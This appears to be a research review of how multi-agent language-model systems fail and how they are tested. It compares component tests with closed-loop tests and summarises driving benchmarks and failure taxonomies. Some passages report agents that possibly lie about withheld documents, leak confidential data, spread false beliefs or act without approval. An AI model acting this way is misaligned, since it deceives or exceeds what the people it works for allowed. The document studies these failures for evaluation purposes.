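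The evidence on how agents influence one another supports that argument more strongly. Agents based on large models agreed with one another more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors, while agents based on small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors. Deference to the first agent explains the near-perfect agreement better than capable models independently reaching the same decision. If they had decided independently, the order should hardly have mattered, but it changed approval rates by at least 14 points.

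Bajaj and colleagues also tested a parallel design, in which the four agents judged each application separately and another agent made the final decision. This removed the effect of order, but the results depended on the choice of model. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the system approved about 98% of applications, including 95% of those from people with low credit scores. With the 70-billion-parameter model and the same topology, it approved 75% of applicants with low scores and 90% of those with high scores.

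None of these experiments varied the models' alignment, so they can't show that alignment matters less than topology. To show that, Bajaj and colleagues would have had to compare better- and worse-aligned models in the same topologies.

Shen and colleagues came closer by varying both the arrangement and the model. They sampled 90 consultancies that differed in size, roles, structure and connections, and found that these features had little effect on the scores. Replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5, however, removed about 91% of the ethics gap in consulting and 95% in the sepsis task. This counts against the claim that topology dominates, but not decisively, because the two models differ in capability as well as alignment, and the replacement did not narrow the gap in the news task. Whether agents work in a team or alone is also a matter of topology, and it made a large difference with Opus 4.1.

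### Were the agents aligned to begin with?

Shen and colleagues conclude that combining aligned agents does not by default produce an aligned system. A sceptic could reply that they never showed the individual agents to be well aligned. In the news run described above, the single agent did far better than the team, but 20% of the articles it recommended were still misinformation, four times the limit. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone. And if an agent stops considering ethics as soon as it receives a narrow task, its alignment was shallow from the start. On this view, the team exposed a fault the agent already had. The sceptic would expect the improvement with Opus 4.5 if better training had repaired part of that fault.

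The other studies don't answer the objection either. SkillReact calls a skill safe if the scanner found no forbidden combination in it. Zhang and colleagues call an update safe if the agent broke no rule in their tests. Bajaj and colleagues gave their agents constraints but did not measure how well aligned the underlying models were.

To settle the question for teams, researchers would have to judge each agent's conduct in the situation where it acted. Shen and colleagues tested their single agents on whole tasks, whereas an agent in a team might receive one part of a task and a colleague's email. A better test would give each agent, on its own, the same instructions and messages that it had in the team. If an agent's response was unacceptable, the fault lay in that component. If every agent's response was acceptable but the joint result still broke the rules, the components were safe individually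 but unsafe together.

The sceptic's reply does not work for the school's locked file, because pupils could still read the answers even if both agents were perfectly aligned. An agent whose task is to send out the password has no reason to withhold it unless it knows the file is in the pupils' folder.

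## Why tests in a fixed context miss coordination failures

A fixed-context test gives a component a prepared input that stays the same whatever that component or the others do. To test the museum agent from the school trip, an engineer might give it a calendar and a plan in which the coach arrives at 9:30, then check which tour it books. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change the inputs it receives next. The museum agent would run alongside the transport agent, which could switch to a later coach while the museum agent was still comparing tours.

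The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual fixed-context test for language-model agents. The tester takes a recorded task, gives the agent the history up to one step and compares its next action with an expert's. AndroidControl, a benchmark for agents that operate phone apps, works this way. According to *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025), such tests are cheaper and simpler to run than interactive ones but generally measure a system's performance less accurately.

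A fixed context works well for checking whether a component's step was locally valid, because the tester knows exactly what the component could observe. But every step in a coordination failure is locally valid, so even a perfect test of this kind would pass every component involved. Fixing the context also prevents some failures from occurring during the test. The museum agent can't act on a stale read if the arrival time never changes, and it can't be affected by a message that another component failed to send if the tester has already put the information in its context.

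### Perfect components, any joint result

Suppose a travel service plans coach trips between Ireland, which measures roads in kilometres, and Northern Ireland, which uses miles. Half of the trips start on each side of the border. One component looks up the distance and passes it on as a number without a unit. Another divides that number by the coach's speed to get the journey time.

For a trip of 100 km (62 miles) at 80 km/h (50 mph), the answer is an hour and a quarter if both components use metric units or both use imperial. If the distance is in kilometres and the speed in miles per hour, the answer is two hours. If the distance is in miles and the speed in kilometres per hour, it is about 47 minutes.

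Each component uses metric units for half of the trips, and a test of either one alone accepts both systems of units. Both components therefore score 100%, whichever of these methods they use to choose:

| How the components choose | Each component uses metric | Units match |
|---|---|---|
| Both use the units of the starting point | 50% | 100% |
| Each chooses at random | 50% | 50% |
| One uses the units of the starting point, the other those of the destination | 50% | 0% |

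Let *q* be the probability that both components use metric units. Each uses them half the time, so the probability that only the first does is 1/2 − *q*, as is the probability that only the second does. That leaves a probability of *q* that both use imperial units. The units therefore match with probability 2*q*, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Separate tests can show that each component uses metric half the time, but they contain no information about *q*.

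Component scores are more informative when a system works if and only if every component is right. If such a system has six components that are each right 97% of the time, it works at least 82% of the time (100% − 6 × 3%), however their errors overlap. This minimum doesn't apply to the travel service, because its failures don't start with a component error.

A component test could catch the unit mismatch if it required a specific unit. But its designer would first have to notice that the components need a common unit, and requiring one would give the system the rule it lacked. The two driving models that Hammond and colleagues trained on different countries' rules also lacked a common rule.

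### Recorded situations and the ones a system reaches

A fixed-context test can also mislead because its situations come from someone else's actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied this problem in programs that learn by copying an expert, such as one that learns a racing game from recordings of a human player. A tester can take situations from the expert's games and count how often the program chooses a different action. But when the program plays by itself, its own actions determine which situations come next. One bad turn may take it to a part of the track where the expert never drove, and its error rate there could be as high as 100%.

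Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the resulting limit. Let *T* be the number of steps in a run, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. Let *ε* be the program's average error rate in the expert's situations. If *J(π)* is the program's expected total cost and *J(π\*)* is the expert's, then

*J(π)* ≤ *J(π\*)* + *εT*².

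Until its first error, the program does what the expert would do, so it encounters only situations the expert would encounter. Its probability of ever making an error is therefore at most *εT*. A run with an error can add at most *T* to the expert's loss, so the expected extra loss is at most *εT* × *T*.

With *ε* = 0.01 and *T* = 50, the recorded test suggests 0.5 errors per run, but the bound allows an extra cost of 25, equal to failing half of the steps. The actual cost depends on when errors occur and whether the program can recover:

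| Errors in the expert's situations | After an error | Errors expected from the recordings | Failed steps in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% at every step | Recovers at once | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1% at every step | Fails at every later step | 0.5 | 10.9 |
| 50% at the first step, none later | Fails at every later step | 0.5 | 25 |

The middle row follows an explanation in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020). The program makes its first error at step *t* with probability *ε*(1 − *ε*)^(*t* − 1) and then fails at every remaining step, for *T* − *t* + 1 failures in total. Over 50 steps, the expected number of failures is 10.9. The last row reaches the bound exactly, so no tighter general bound exists.

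Something similar happens when a component's output becomes its next input. Ross and colleagues cite Kääriäinen's example of a program that predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. During training it always receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last output. With the same error rate and length, the formula for this example gives about 9.4 wrong items instead of 0.5.

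The total extra cost can be much smaller if errors are easy to recover from. Ross and colleagues prove that if the expert could take over after any single error and finish the run at an extra cost of at most *u*, the program's total extra cost is at most *uεT*, which is 1.5 for *u* = 3. But here *ε* must be the error rate in the situations that the program itself reaches, which a test on the expert's recordings does not measure.

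Ross and colleagues applied this insight in a training method called DAgger. The program plays, the expert marks the right action for each situation the program reached, and the program trains on these examples together with the old ones. In their experiments on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger worked better than earlier methods. A tester could collect contexts from a system's own runs in the same way, which would make a fixed-context test more realistic.

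Such contexts can still go out of date in a modular system, because each component's surroundings include the other components. The bound assumes that those surroundings behave as they did in the recordings. If *ε* = 0, it guarantees that the program does as well as the expert, but this guarantee no longer holds if engineers replace another component. For example, the museum agent's recordings might come from a period when the transport agent always booked first. If a new transport agent waits for the tour to be booked, the museum agent will face a plan with no arrival time, which none of the recordings contains, even though the museum agent has not changed or made an error.

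### How configurations multiply

Testing every combination of components would avoid relying on separate scores, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten components with three versions each can form 3¹⁰ = 59,049 systems, while testing every version separately takes only 30 tests. *DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that one driving model took about 103 seconds per scene in a closed-loop simulation, so 200 scenes would take nearly six hours. Testing all 59,049 systems on that many scenes each, one system after another, would take about 39 years at that rate. A fourth version of a single component would add another 19,683 systems.

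An operator who runs only one of these systems needs to test only that one, until a component changes. The full number of systems matters more when suppliers update components on their own schedules or users choose their own combinations, as they do with the agent skills that SkillReact scanned.

Testing pairs is a compromise that requires fewer tests. The ten components have 405 pairs of versions, and 27 well-chosen systems include every one of them. This can find a conflict between two components, but it can miss one that requires three, such as those Zhang and colleagues found among harness updates. No fixed group size is enough for every system. Running a pair together reveals a conflict only if the test also includes a situation that triggers it. The school's two agents would have passed a test on any day when the cheapest coach arrived before 10:00.

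### Better predictions without better driving

Driving research has the best measurements of how far fixed-context scores and closed-loop results diverge. Driving researchers call fixed-context tests "open-loop". *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) combined eight predictors with two planners to test whether more accurate predictions lead to better driving.

Six of the eight predictors were neural networks: three published models and a smaller "Mini" version of each. The seventh, a simpler predictor, extrapolated each road user's current motion. The eighth, called the oracle, supplied the road users' actual movements. One planner, MPCC, used only the most probable path for each road user. The other, RBMPCC, prepared for several possible paths and delayed committing to one plan.

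Every combination drove through the same 50 simulated scenes, each 15 seconds long and based on a recording of real traffic. Bouzidi and colleagues chose scenes in which the car had to deal with another road user, for example while merging or turning at an intersection. Each run received a score from 0 to 1 for safety, progress and comfort, with a 0 if the car caused a collision or left the drivable area.

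The second column below gives the fixed-context result, which is the average distance between a road user's true path and the closest predicted path, measured on separate recordings. Extrapolation has two values because one version predicted a single path and the other predicted six.

| Predictor | Prediction error (metres) | Driving score with MPCC | Driving score with RBMPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
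| Oracle | 0 | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.50 | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.53 | 0.693 | 0.836 |
| MTR | 0.60 | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| Autobot | 0.60 | 0.585 | 0.790 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Autobot-Mini | 1.20 | 0.580 | 0.805 |
| Extrapolation | 3.89 or 2.23 | 0.697 | 0.748 |

With RBMPCC, the oracle scored highest and extrapolation lowest, so large differences in accuracy mattered, but small differences did not reliably predict the score. MTR-Mini was less accurate than four of the other five networks and has 86% fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) than MTR, yet only the oracle scored higher.

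The value of a predictor also depended on its planner. With MPCC, extrapolation equalled the best neural networks and beat Wayformer, the most accurate of them, but with RBMPCC it came last. A single accuracy score for each predictor can't explain both rankings. Switching from MPCC to RBMPCC raised every predictor's score, and extrapolation with RBMPCC did as well as the oracle with MPCC. A team using MPCC would have gained more from switching planners than from perfect predictions.

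Unstable predictions may be part of the explanation. The two Autobot models changed their predictions from one moment to the next about twice as much as the other networks, and their scores with MPCC were by far the worst. When the most probable path kept switching, MPCC had to keep changing its plan. Unstable predictions caused a similar problem in the Tempe crash. Prediction benchmarks usually require one prediction per road user in each scene, so they can't measure this switching.

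The predictors also made larger errors during the simulated drives than on the recordings. Wayformer's average error was 0.50 metres on familiar kinds of data, 0.57 metres on recordings from the unfamiliar nuPlan dataset and 0.87 metres in the 50 simulated scenes. This fits the argument about recorded situations, but Bouzidi and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to their choice of difficult scenes. They suggest that feedback from the planner may also have contributed, but the experiment does not separate the two causes.

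The results are too imprecise to rank similar predictors. With 50 scenes, a single scene can change an average score by 0.02, and MTR-Mini outscored MTR by only 0.032 when both were paired with RBMPCC. With MPCC, the two tied and MTR-Mini had more collisions (8 compared with 6), although Bouzidi and colleagues write that the smaller model consistently outperformed the larger one. The benefit of the better planner is more convincing because it appeared with all eight predictors and reached 0.225.

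The loop was also only partly closed. The car's movements affected what it encountered next, but the other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did. This made the comparison fairer, because every combination faced the same traffic, but the experiment could not reveal failures caused by other drivers' reactions.

Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern in whole driving models. They recreated 800 traffic scenes from 15 intersections in Beijing and trained five models on half of them. They then measured how far each model's planned path was from the recorded one and how often the model completed a simulated route without a collision or traffic violation.

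| Model | Distance from recorded path (metres) | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.89 | 35.0% |
| MomAD | 0.98 | 29.6% |
| UniAD | 1.08 | 47.0% |
| TCP | 2.56 | 10.0% |
| AD-MLP | 8.36 | 1.0% |

The fixed-context measure separated the three better models from the two weak ones but did not identify the best. Other traffic again followed its recorded path, and Yu and colleagues shortened the training of UniAD, so the table does not reliably rank the models at their best.

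AD-MLP plans from the car's past movement, without using its cameras. On nuScenes, an older dataset of mostly simple driving, the same approach did well in fixed-context tests. Its poor result at busy intersections supports Yu and colleagues' view that such tests are more useful when the recorded scenes are difficult and varied.

### A fixed-context score that worked better

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence in favour of fixed-context tests. It compares published results from two driving benchmarks. NAVSIM scores one four-second plan for a recorded scene against the recorded movements of other traffic. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test with 220 short routes in a simulator, where other road users react to the car. Its driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for violations.

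Eight driving methods had complete results on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. Their scores on the two benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Only three of the 28 pairs of methods changed order between the benchmarks.

The older measure, distance from the recorded path, did much worse. Since a smaller distance should go with better driving, a perfect measure would have a correlation of −1. Wang and colleagues report −0.36 across seven methods, although the values in their table give −0.14. Neither figure differs significantly from zero, but seven methods are too few to rule out a relationship.

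NAVSIM's score is more informative because it depends on the likely consequences of a plan. A distance measure penalises a car equally for being a metre further back in its lane and for being a metre too close to a cyclist. It also penalises a safe plan that merely differs from what the recorded driver did. NAVSIM instead calculates

NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12.

NC is 0 if the plan causes a collision, and DAC is 0 if the plan leaves the drivable area, so either violation makes the whole score 0. The remaining terms measure the time left before a possible collision (TTC), comfort (C) and progress along the route (EP). For example, a safe and comfortable plan that makes 60% of the possible progress scores (5 + 2 + 3)/12 = 0.83.

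Progress correlated more closely with closed-loop driving than any other single term, at 0.83, compared with 0.45 for avoiding collisions. All eight methods avoided collisions in at least 97.8% of cases, so the collision term could hardly distinguish between them, and its lower correlation doesn't show that collisions are unimportant. Several formulas, including one that multiplied only the collision, drivable-area and progress terms, also gave a correlation of 0.90, so eight methods are too few to identify the best formula.

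Yu and colleagues found independent evidence that measuring consequences is useful. They tested several versions of UniAD saved during training and found that a fixed-context collision rate tracked closed-loop success, though with large fluctuations. Distance from the recorded path followed a different trend.

The correlation of 0.90 is based on only eight methods, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to nearly 1. The methods' Bench2Drive scores also ranged from 45.8 to 89.2, and a general improvement in driving models could raise both scores together. A fixed-context score can therefore distinguish an old method from a much better new one but still be too inaccurate to choose between two good ones.

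The most prominent reversal involved SafeDrive, which came third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overly cautious driving, which lost points for slowness, but their data fit this explanation poorly. The two methods that overtook SafeDrive had made less progress on NAVSIM than SafeDrive had. They also write that the Bench2Drive rules they used record slow driving separately, so it should not have directly reduced the driving score. Chance may have contributed too, because the same model's score can vary by about 5 points between runs, and SafeDrive finished 7 and 9 points behind the methods that overtook it.

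Some closed-loop failures would be hard to detect with any score based on a short plan and recorded traffic. If a car cuts in front of another, the other car stays on its recorded path in NAVSIM but may brake or swerve in a closed loop. Small delays can also grow over a whole route. For example, Wang and colleagues describe a car that drives slightly too slowly, misses a green light and falls further behind. They call this the snowball effect and suggest it may cause the remaining differences, but they did not test this.

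Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that NAVSIM-style scores are useful as indirect evidence but cannot replace closed-loop tests. They recommend using both, partly because closed-loop results depend on how realistic the simulator is.

Fixed-context tests may be more reliable when engineers make a larger version of the same model. Wang and colleagues cite research on a single family of driving models at Waymo, which operates driverless taxis. As these models grew and trained on more data, their fixed-context errors and closed-loop failures fell together in a regular way. The relationship did not hold between models with different designs.

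### From cars to language-model agents

The argument about matching units and the count of configurations both apply to any components, including language-model agents. The driving measurements apply less directly to other systems. Only *Closing the Loop* exchanged one component and kept the others the same. The other comparisons tested whole driving methods, so they show how recorded situations can mislead, but not how well component scores predict joint success.

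Single agents show a similar gap between first steps and final results. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) tested 12 language models on 119 Chinese chess positions in which the model could force a win. A fixed-context test might check only whether the model finds the right first move. In one of two test conditions, models played the stored first move in 26.1% of games but won only 13.9% of those games against a chess program.

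Ordinary accumulation of errors could produce that gap, without anything as severe as the quadratic bound. A model that needed three further moves and found each with a probability of 52% would win about 14% of the time. A fairer fixed-context test would check every position on the way to the win. The experiment also involved one agent and an opponent, so it is evidence about closed-loop play, not about coordination between components.

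Testing a position only once can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. In three attempts at each position, the best model won at least once on 46 of the positions but won all three times on only 7.

Language-model agents may recover from mistakes more easily than cars. An agent can often reread a file or undo an edit, which keeps *u*, the damage from one mistake, small, but it can't easily take back a payment or an email. The damage from a given error rate therefore depends on which actions the harness allows, and a list of correct and incorrect next steps does not show that.

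NAVSIM's approach could also improve fixed-context tests for agents. In the school trip example, a tester could check the museum agent's booking against the coach's arrival time instead of against an expert's booking. This would detect the failure even though the agent didn't have the arrival time. But the tester would have to know that the booking had to fit the arrival time. Almost every car journey has the same basic requirements, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road, while each task for a team of agents may have different ones.

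Recorded behaviour probably also becomes unrealistic sooner in a conversation than in traffic. Over four seconds, most cars continue roughly as they did in the recording, but if an agent asks another agent a different question than it did in the recording, the recorded reply may make no sense.

*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) reasonably accepts fixed-context tests for measuring abilities that agents need, such as following instructions and choosing tools, and for assessing decisions based on a supplied history. It requires interactive tests for claims about how agents behave in a closed loop. A well-designed fixed-context score might still predict the results of an interactive test, as NAVSIM's did for driving. To find out, researchers would have to score the same teams of agents both ways, with enough teams to tell whether the fixed-context score usefully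 predicts the interactive one or both just rise as the models improve.

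## What tests of the whole system can and cannot show

A test of the whole system lets the components change one another's inputs, so it can expose failures that cannot occur when each component's context is fixed. In the school trip example, a tester who checked both bookings would find that the class misses its tour. But the tester could not tell from the missed tour whether the transport agent never sent the arrival time, an orchestrator shortened it or the museum agent ignored it, and each problem needs a different repair.

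Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, also complain that benchmarks usually give a single number that shows whether an agent failed but not why. To find the reason, researchers read the trace, the recorded sequence of messages and actions from one run.

### Lucky passes and hidden errors

The same system can behave differently each time it runs, because language models generate text partly at random and tools respond at different speeds. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) reports three runs of its experiments, since systems that adapt their own connections can end up with different ones. Detecting rare failures takes far more runs. A system that fails 5% of the time has a 60% chance of passing all ten of ten tests (0.95¹⁰). Even 20 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 14% (at 95%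 confidence), and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure.

A correct result can also hide a failure along the way. Pitre and colleagues had a language model look for errors in 500 debates that ended with the right answer, without telling it the outcome. It found at least one error in 91.2% of them. The table compares these debates with failed ones, adjusting for the mix of questions.

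| Type of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering from a mistake | 37% | 94% |
| Reaching agreement | 51% | 93% |
| Coordinating the work | 14% | 53% |
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Using tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, so finding one in a failed debate is weak evidence that it caused the failure. The difference in recovery is harder to interpret because a debate that contains a mistake and ends with the wrong answer has, almost by definition, failed to recover. A model that can work out the right answer may detect this without being given the outcome.

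*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), a study of agents that carry out investigations, found a similar contrast. With Gemini-3-Flash, agents repeated steps in 71% of failed runs but also in 59% of successful ones. They checked their work incorrectly in 66% of failed runs but only 14% of successful ones. Counting problems only in failed runs would have made repeated steps look like the bigger cause.

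### How MAST classifies failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known classification of these problems, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Annotators read more than 150 traces from five open-source agent frameworks, some of which imitate a software company, with agents that design, write and test a program. The annotators started without a fixed list of categories, compared each problem they found with their earlier notes, and continued until new traces added nothing new. The work took each annotator over 20 hours and produced 14 failure modes in three classes.

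| Class | Failure modes | Share, first chart | Share, second chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | Disobeying the task; disobeying the role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop | 41.77% | 37.17% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Restarting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning | 36.94% | 31.41% |
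| Task verification | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking incorrectly | 21.30% | 31.41% |

The April 2025 version of the paper shows the two sets of shares in separate charts. The current edition gives 32.3% for inter-agent misalignment, but some reviews, such as *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), still cite the 37%. These figures are shares of the problems found, not of runs, because one run can contain several problems. They also depend on which frameworks and tasks the researchers chose.

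To test the definitions, three annotators independently labelled the same traces. With the first version of the taxonomy, they agreed only slightly more than expected by chance (κ = 0.24). They merged, split and rewrote the failure modes together over several rounds, and their agreement rose to 0.88. This shows that the people who wrote the definitions can apply them consistently, but newcomers may find it harder. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three software engineers practised with four categories derived from MAST and then reached a κ of 0.62 on a run's main category.

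Cemri and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, apply the taxonomy. Its labels matched the experts' 94% of the time, with a κ of 0.77. The 94% agreement is less impressive than it seems because most failure modes are absent from most traces. If o1 and the experts marked failures about equally often, these figures imply that a labeller that never marked a failure would match the experts about 85% of the time.

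The public dataset has since grown to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, eight benchmarks and five language models. A language model labelled all the traces. The human labels released with the dataset cover 19 traces, which the annotators used to test their agreement.

MAST's classes can't be used to count coordination failures, because the taxonomy does not record whether each step was locally valid. An agent that decides to do one thing and then does another has made an ordinary component error, but MAST classifies it as inter-agent misalignment. This mode makes up about 14% of all the problems in the first chart, and without it inter-agent misalignment would fall from 37% to 23%. Conversely, MAST classifies the loss of conversation history as a specification issue, although it may result from a handoff in which each component did its task.

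### Where the 41% to 87% failure rates come from

Cemri and colleagues charted failure rates between 41% and 86.7% for six open-source multi-agent systems on benchmark tasks. Shah (2025), in *Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a guide from the software vendor Augment Code, mistakenly presents these as failure rates "in production". Hayes, in *79% of Multi-Agent Failures Are Specification Problems*, likewise describes MAST's traces as production failures.

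| System | Benchmark | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| AG2 | OlympiadBench (competition problems) | 41.0% |
| MetaGPT | ProgramDev (small programs) | 60.0% |
| Magentic-One | GAIA (questions requiring tools) | 62.0% |
| ChatDev | ProgramDev | 66.7% |
| HyperAgent | SWE-bench Lite (software repairs) | 74.7% |
| AppWorld | Test-C (tasks across several applications) | 86.7% |

The systems used GPT-4o and Claude-3 models, which are several generations old. Cemri and colleagues warn that the rates are not directly comparable because the benchmarks differ. The rates also don't measure coordination, because a team that could not solve a competition problem counts as a failure even if its agents worked together well.

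The 79% in Hayes's title has a similar problem. It is the sum of specification issues (41.77%) and inter-agent misalignment (36.94%) in the first set of shares, so almost half of these "specification problems" are inter-agent misalignment.

### Newer taxonomies and the same events

Two taxonomies from 2026 divide failures differently. Pitre and colleagues built theirs from debates. Its six main classes correspond to the rows of the table above, plus one for communication. A language model did most of the sorting, and people checked a sample of 200 debates. When annotators described the errors in their own words, 93.4% fit one of the taxonomy's detailed labels.

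This taxonomy labels behaviour by its effect, so a debate can appear in several classes. If agents change their answers until no stable majority remains, they have failed to reach agreement. If the changes lead them away from a correction they had already accepted, they have also failed to recover.

In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied agents that work for different people or organisations. They recorded more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios, from legal work to contract negotiations, using recent models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had its own private documents, tools and permissions. The paper's taxonomy sorts 20 failure modes into four classes: failures to find and use other agents, to keep facts and records consistent, to check claims, and to act properly towards one's client and follow the rules.

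Shekkizhar and colleagues scored each run in three ways: what the computer environment recorded, whether the finished work was correct, and whether each agent acted in its client's interest. A run can do well on one score and badly on another. For example, an agent may submit a correct document after leaking confidential data in a message. In one legal scenario, an agent said that an expert's report had not been provided, although another agent had it and nobody had asked for it. It was impossible to tell from the messages alone whether the first agent was mistaken or lying.

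With all the models, agents usually contacted one another only if the task named what the other agent held, and no agent in any of the traces returned to a source to check another agent's factual claim. A test that checked only the final work would miss both patterns whenever the work happened to be correct.

Applied to the school trip, the definitions of MAST and of this newer taxonomy would probably give these results:

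| Event | MAST | Shekkizhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The museum agent books before the transport agent answers its question | Task verification | Consistency of facts and records |
| The museum agent never asks when the coach will arrive | Inter-agent misalignment | Finding and using other agents |
| The museum agent accepts a wrong arrival time without checking it | Task verification | Checking claims |

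A count based on MAST's inter-agent class would include only the second event, even though all three depend on an exchange between agents. Some events don't fit any single MAST mode. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes forecasting agents that settled on a midpoint while trying to agree, a behavior that the closest MAST mode matched only approximately.

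Comparisons between systems can also mislead because, as *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) points out, several inter-agent failure modes can occur only if agents communicate. Agents that never exchange messages can't ignore one another's messages, so they may seem to coordinate better than agents that communicate and make mistakes. Failure counts from two systems are comparable only if their agents had similar opportunities to communicate.

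### Following a planted item through a team

Failure taxonomies start from observed failures, so researchers have to work out what should have happened. *AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by planting a known item in one agent's context and tracking it through the team. Its 900 tasks cover software engineering, software operations and data engineering.

In one of their examples, three agents prepare a program for release. The first specifies a verified copy of the program, and the second, working from different information, specifies another copy. The third writes a complete and valid release file that uses the second agent's copy. A check that the file is valid passes, but a search for the verified copy shows that the first agent's instruction was lost.

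The benchmark measures four kinds of failure:

| Failure | What the researchers plant | What they measure | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint decay | A rule for one agent, followed by colleagues' invitations to break it | Share of its turns that break the rule | 0.9% | 10.1% |
| Information loss | An identifier that agents should pass on unchanged | How far it travels through the team | 94.0% | 62.6% |
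| Belief contagion | A false statement in one agent's context | Share of later responses that rely on it | 17.7% | 40.3% |
| Leakage | Private text from an earlier task | Share that reappears in the next task | 2.6% | 4.9% |

Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B was best on the first two measures, GPT-4.1 mini was best on the other two, and Llama 3.1 8B was worst on all four. A single overall score would not show that a team based on Qwen keeps rules well but is more likely than one based on GPT-4.1 mini to spread a false belief.

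The tasks also vary how the agents are connected, which explained 7% to 40% of the variation in how far an identifier travelled, about as much as the choice of model did. Agents lost more information when several branches met at one agent than when messages passed along a chain. An agent that combined conflicting messages tended to drop a constraint that only one branch had supplied.

This evidence is weaker than an experiment that changes only the connections. Mazumder and colleagues designed each task for a particular arrangement, reasoning that a code review naturally forms a chain and a group decision does not. They compared tasks of similar complexity from the same field, but the content still differed. Bajaj and colleagues, by contrast, used the same loan applications for every ordering of the agents.

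Mazumder and colleagues also conclude that a poor arrangement can make highly capable models fail, but all four models they tested were small or inexpensive. When they checked their measures, making the false statement more plausible clearly increased its spread (a correlation of 0.41), but the effect of stronger attempts to cause leakage (0.15) could be due to chance.

### Anthropic's tests of larger groups

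Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments in which up to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. All the games were poor, so the quality of the final product showed little about how the teams had worked. Anthropic therefore also measured the fraction of pull requests (proposed code changes) that the agents merged into the main program, and how much they worked on one another's files.

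In groups of 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but closed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with substantial work on shared files. Counting merged changes alone would not have shown whether agents coordinated well or just worked in separate files.

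Another experiment produced a failure that would be hard to predict from one agent's behavior. The agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. They had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. One run had 2.4 million requests and only 117 accepted jobs. Agents based on the same model are especially prone to such congestion because they tend to make the same choice. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branch the same name.

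Anthropic also repeated the hidden-profile test with newer models, in which groups of four agents had to choose between two options. Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. Single agents with all the facts were right nearly every time. Several 2026 models therefore still shared information poorly in groups, although the strongest one largely overcame this problem on these tasks.

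### Assigning a failure to an agent and a step

The cause of a failure may come long before the first visible symptom. For example, an agent may pay for a coach without the teacher's approval because a summary written forty steps earlier left out the condition that she approve it first. Failure attribution is the task of identifying, from the trace, which agent and which step caused the failure.

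*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for identifying the agent and step responsible for a failure. It contains failed runs from 127 agent systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of them, and people designed the other, Magentic-One. The researchers excluded some of Magentic-One's runs because the long logs were too complex to annotate. Later methods listed in *MASIF* (2026) use causal inference or change a run to test a suspected cause. Pitre and colleagues still describe the responsible agent and the decisive step as difficult to locate.

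Disagreement among human annotators limits how precisely anyone can score these methods. In *Repair or Resample?*, all three annotators chose the same point of failure in 73.88% of cases, and at least two did so in 95.90%. A fourth annotator then reviewed the evidence and could overrule the others. A method that disagreed with the final label might therefore have chosen the same point as one of the annotators.

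Automatic judges have similar difficulties. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that faulty runs often finish without any error message. When several language models received the same final answers along with the correct ones, they disagreed about the detailed causes of the failures. The models did not have the full traces, which might have settled some of the disagreements.

A more direct test is to correct the suspected step and run the system again from there. One successful rerun proves little, because a system that already solves the task 40% of the time has a 40% chance of succeeding after a correction that makes no difference. The tester has to rerun the system many times from the same point, with and without the correction, and compare the success rates.

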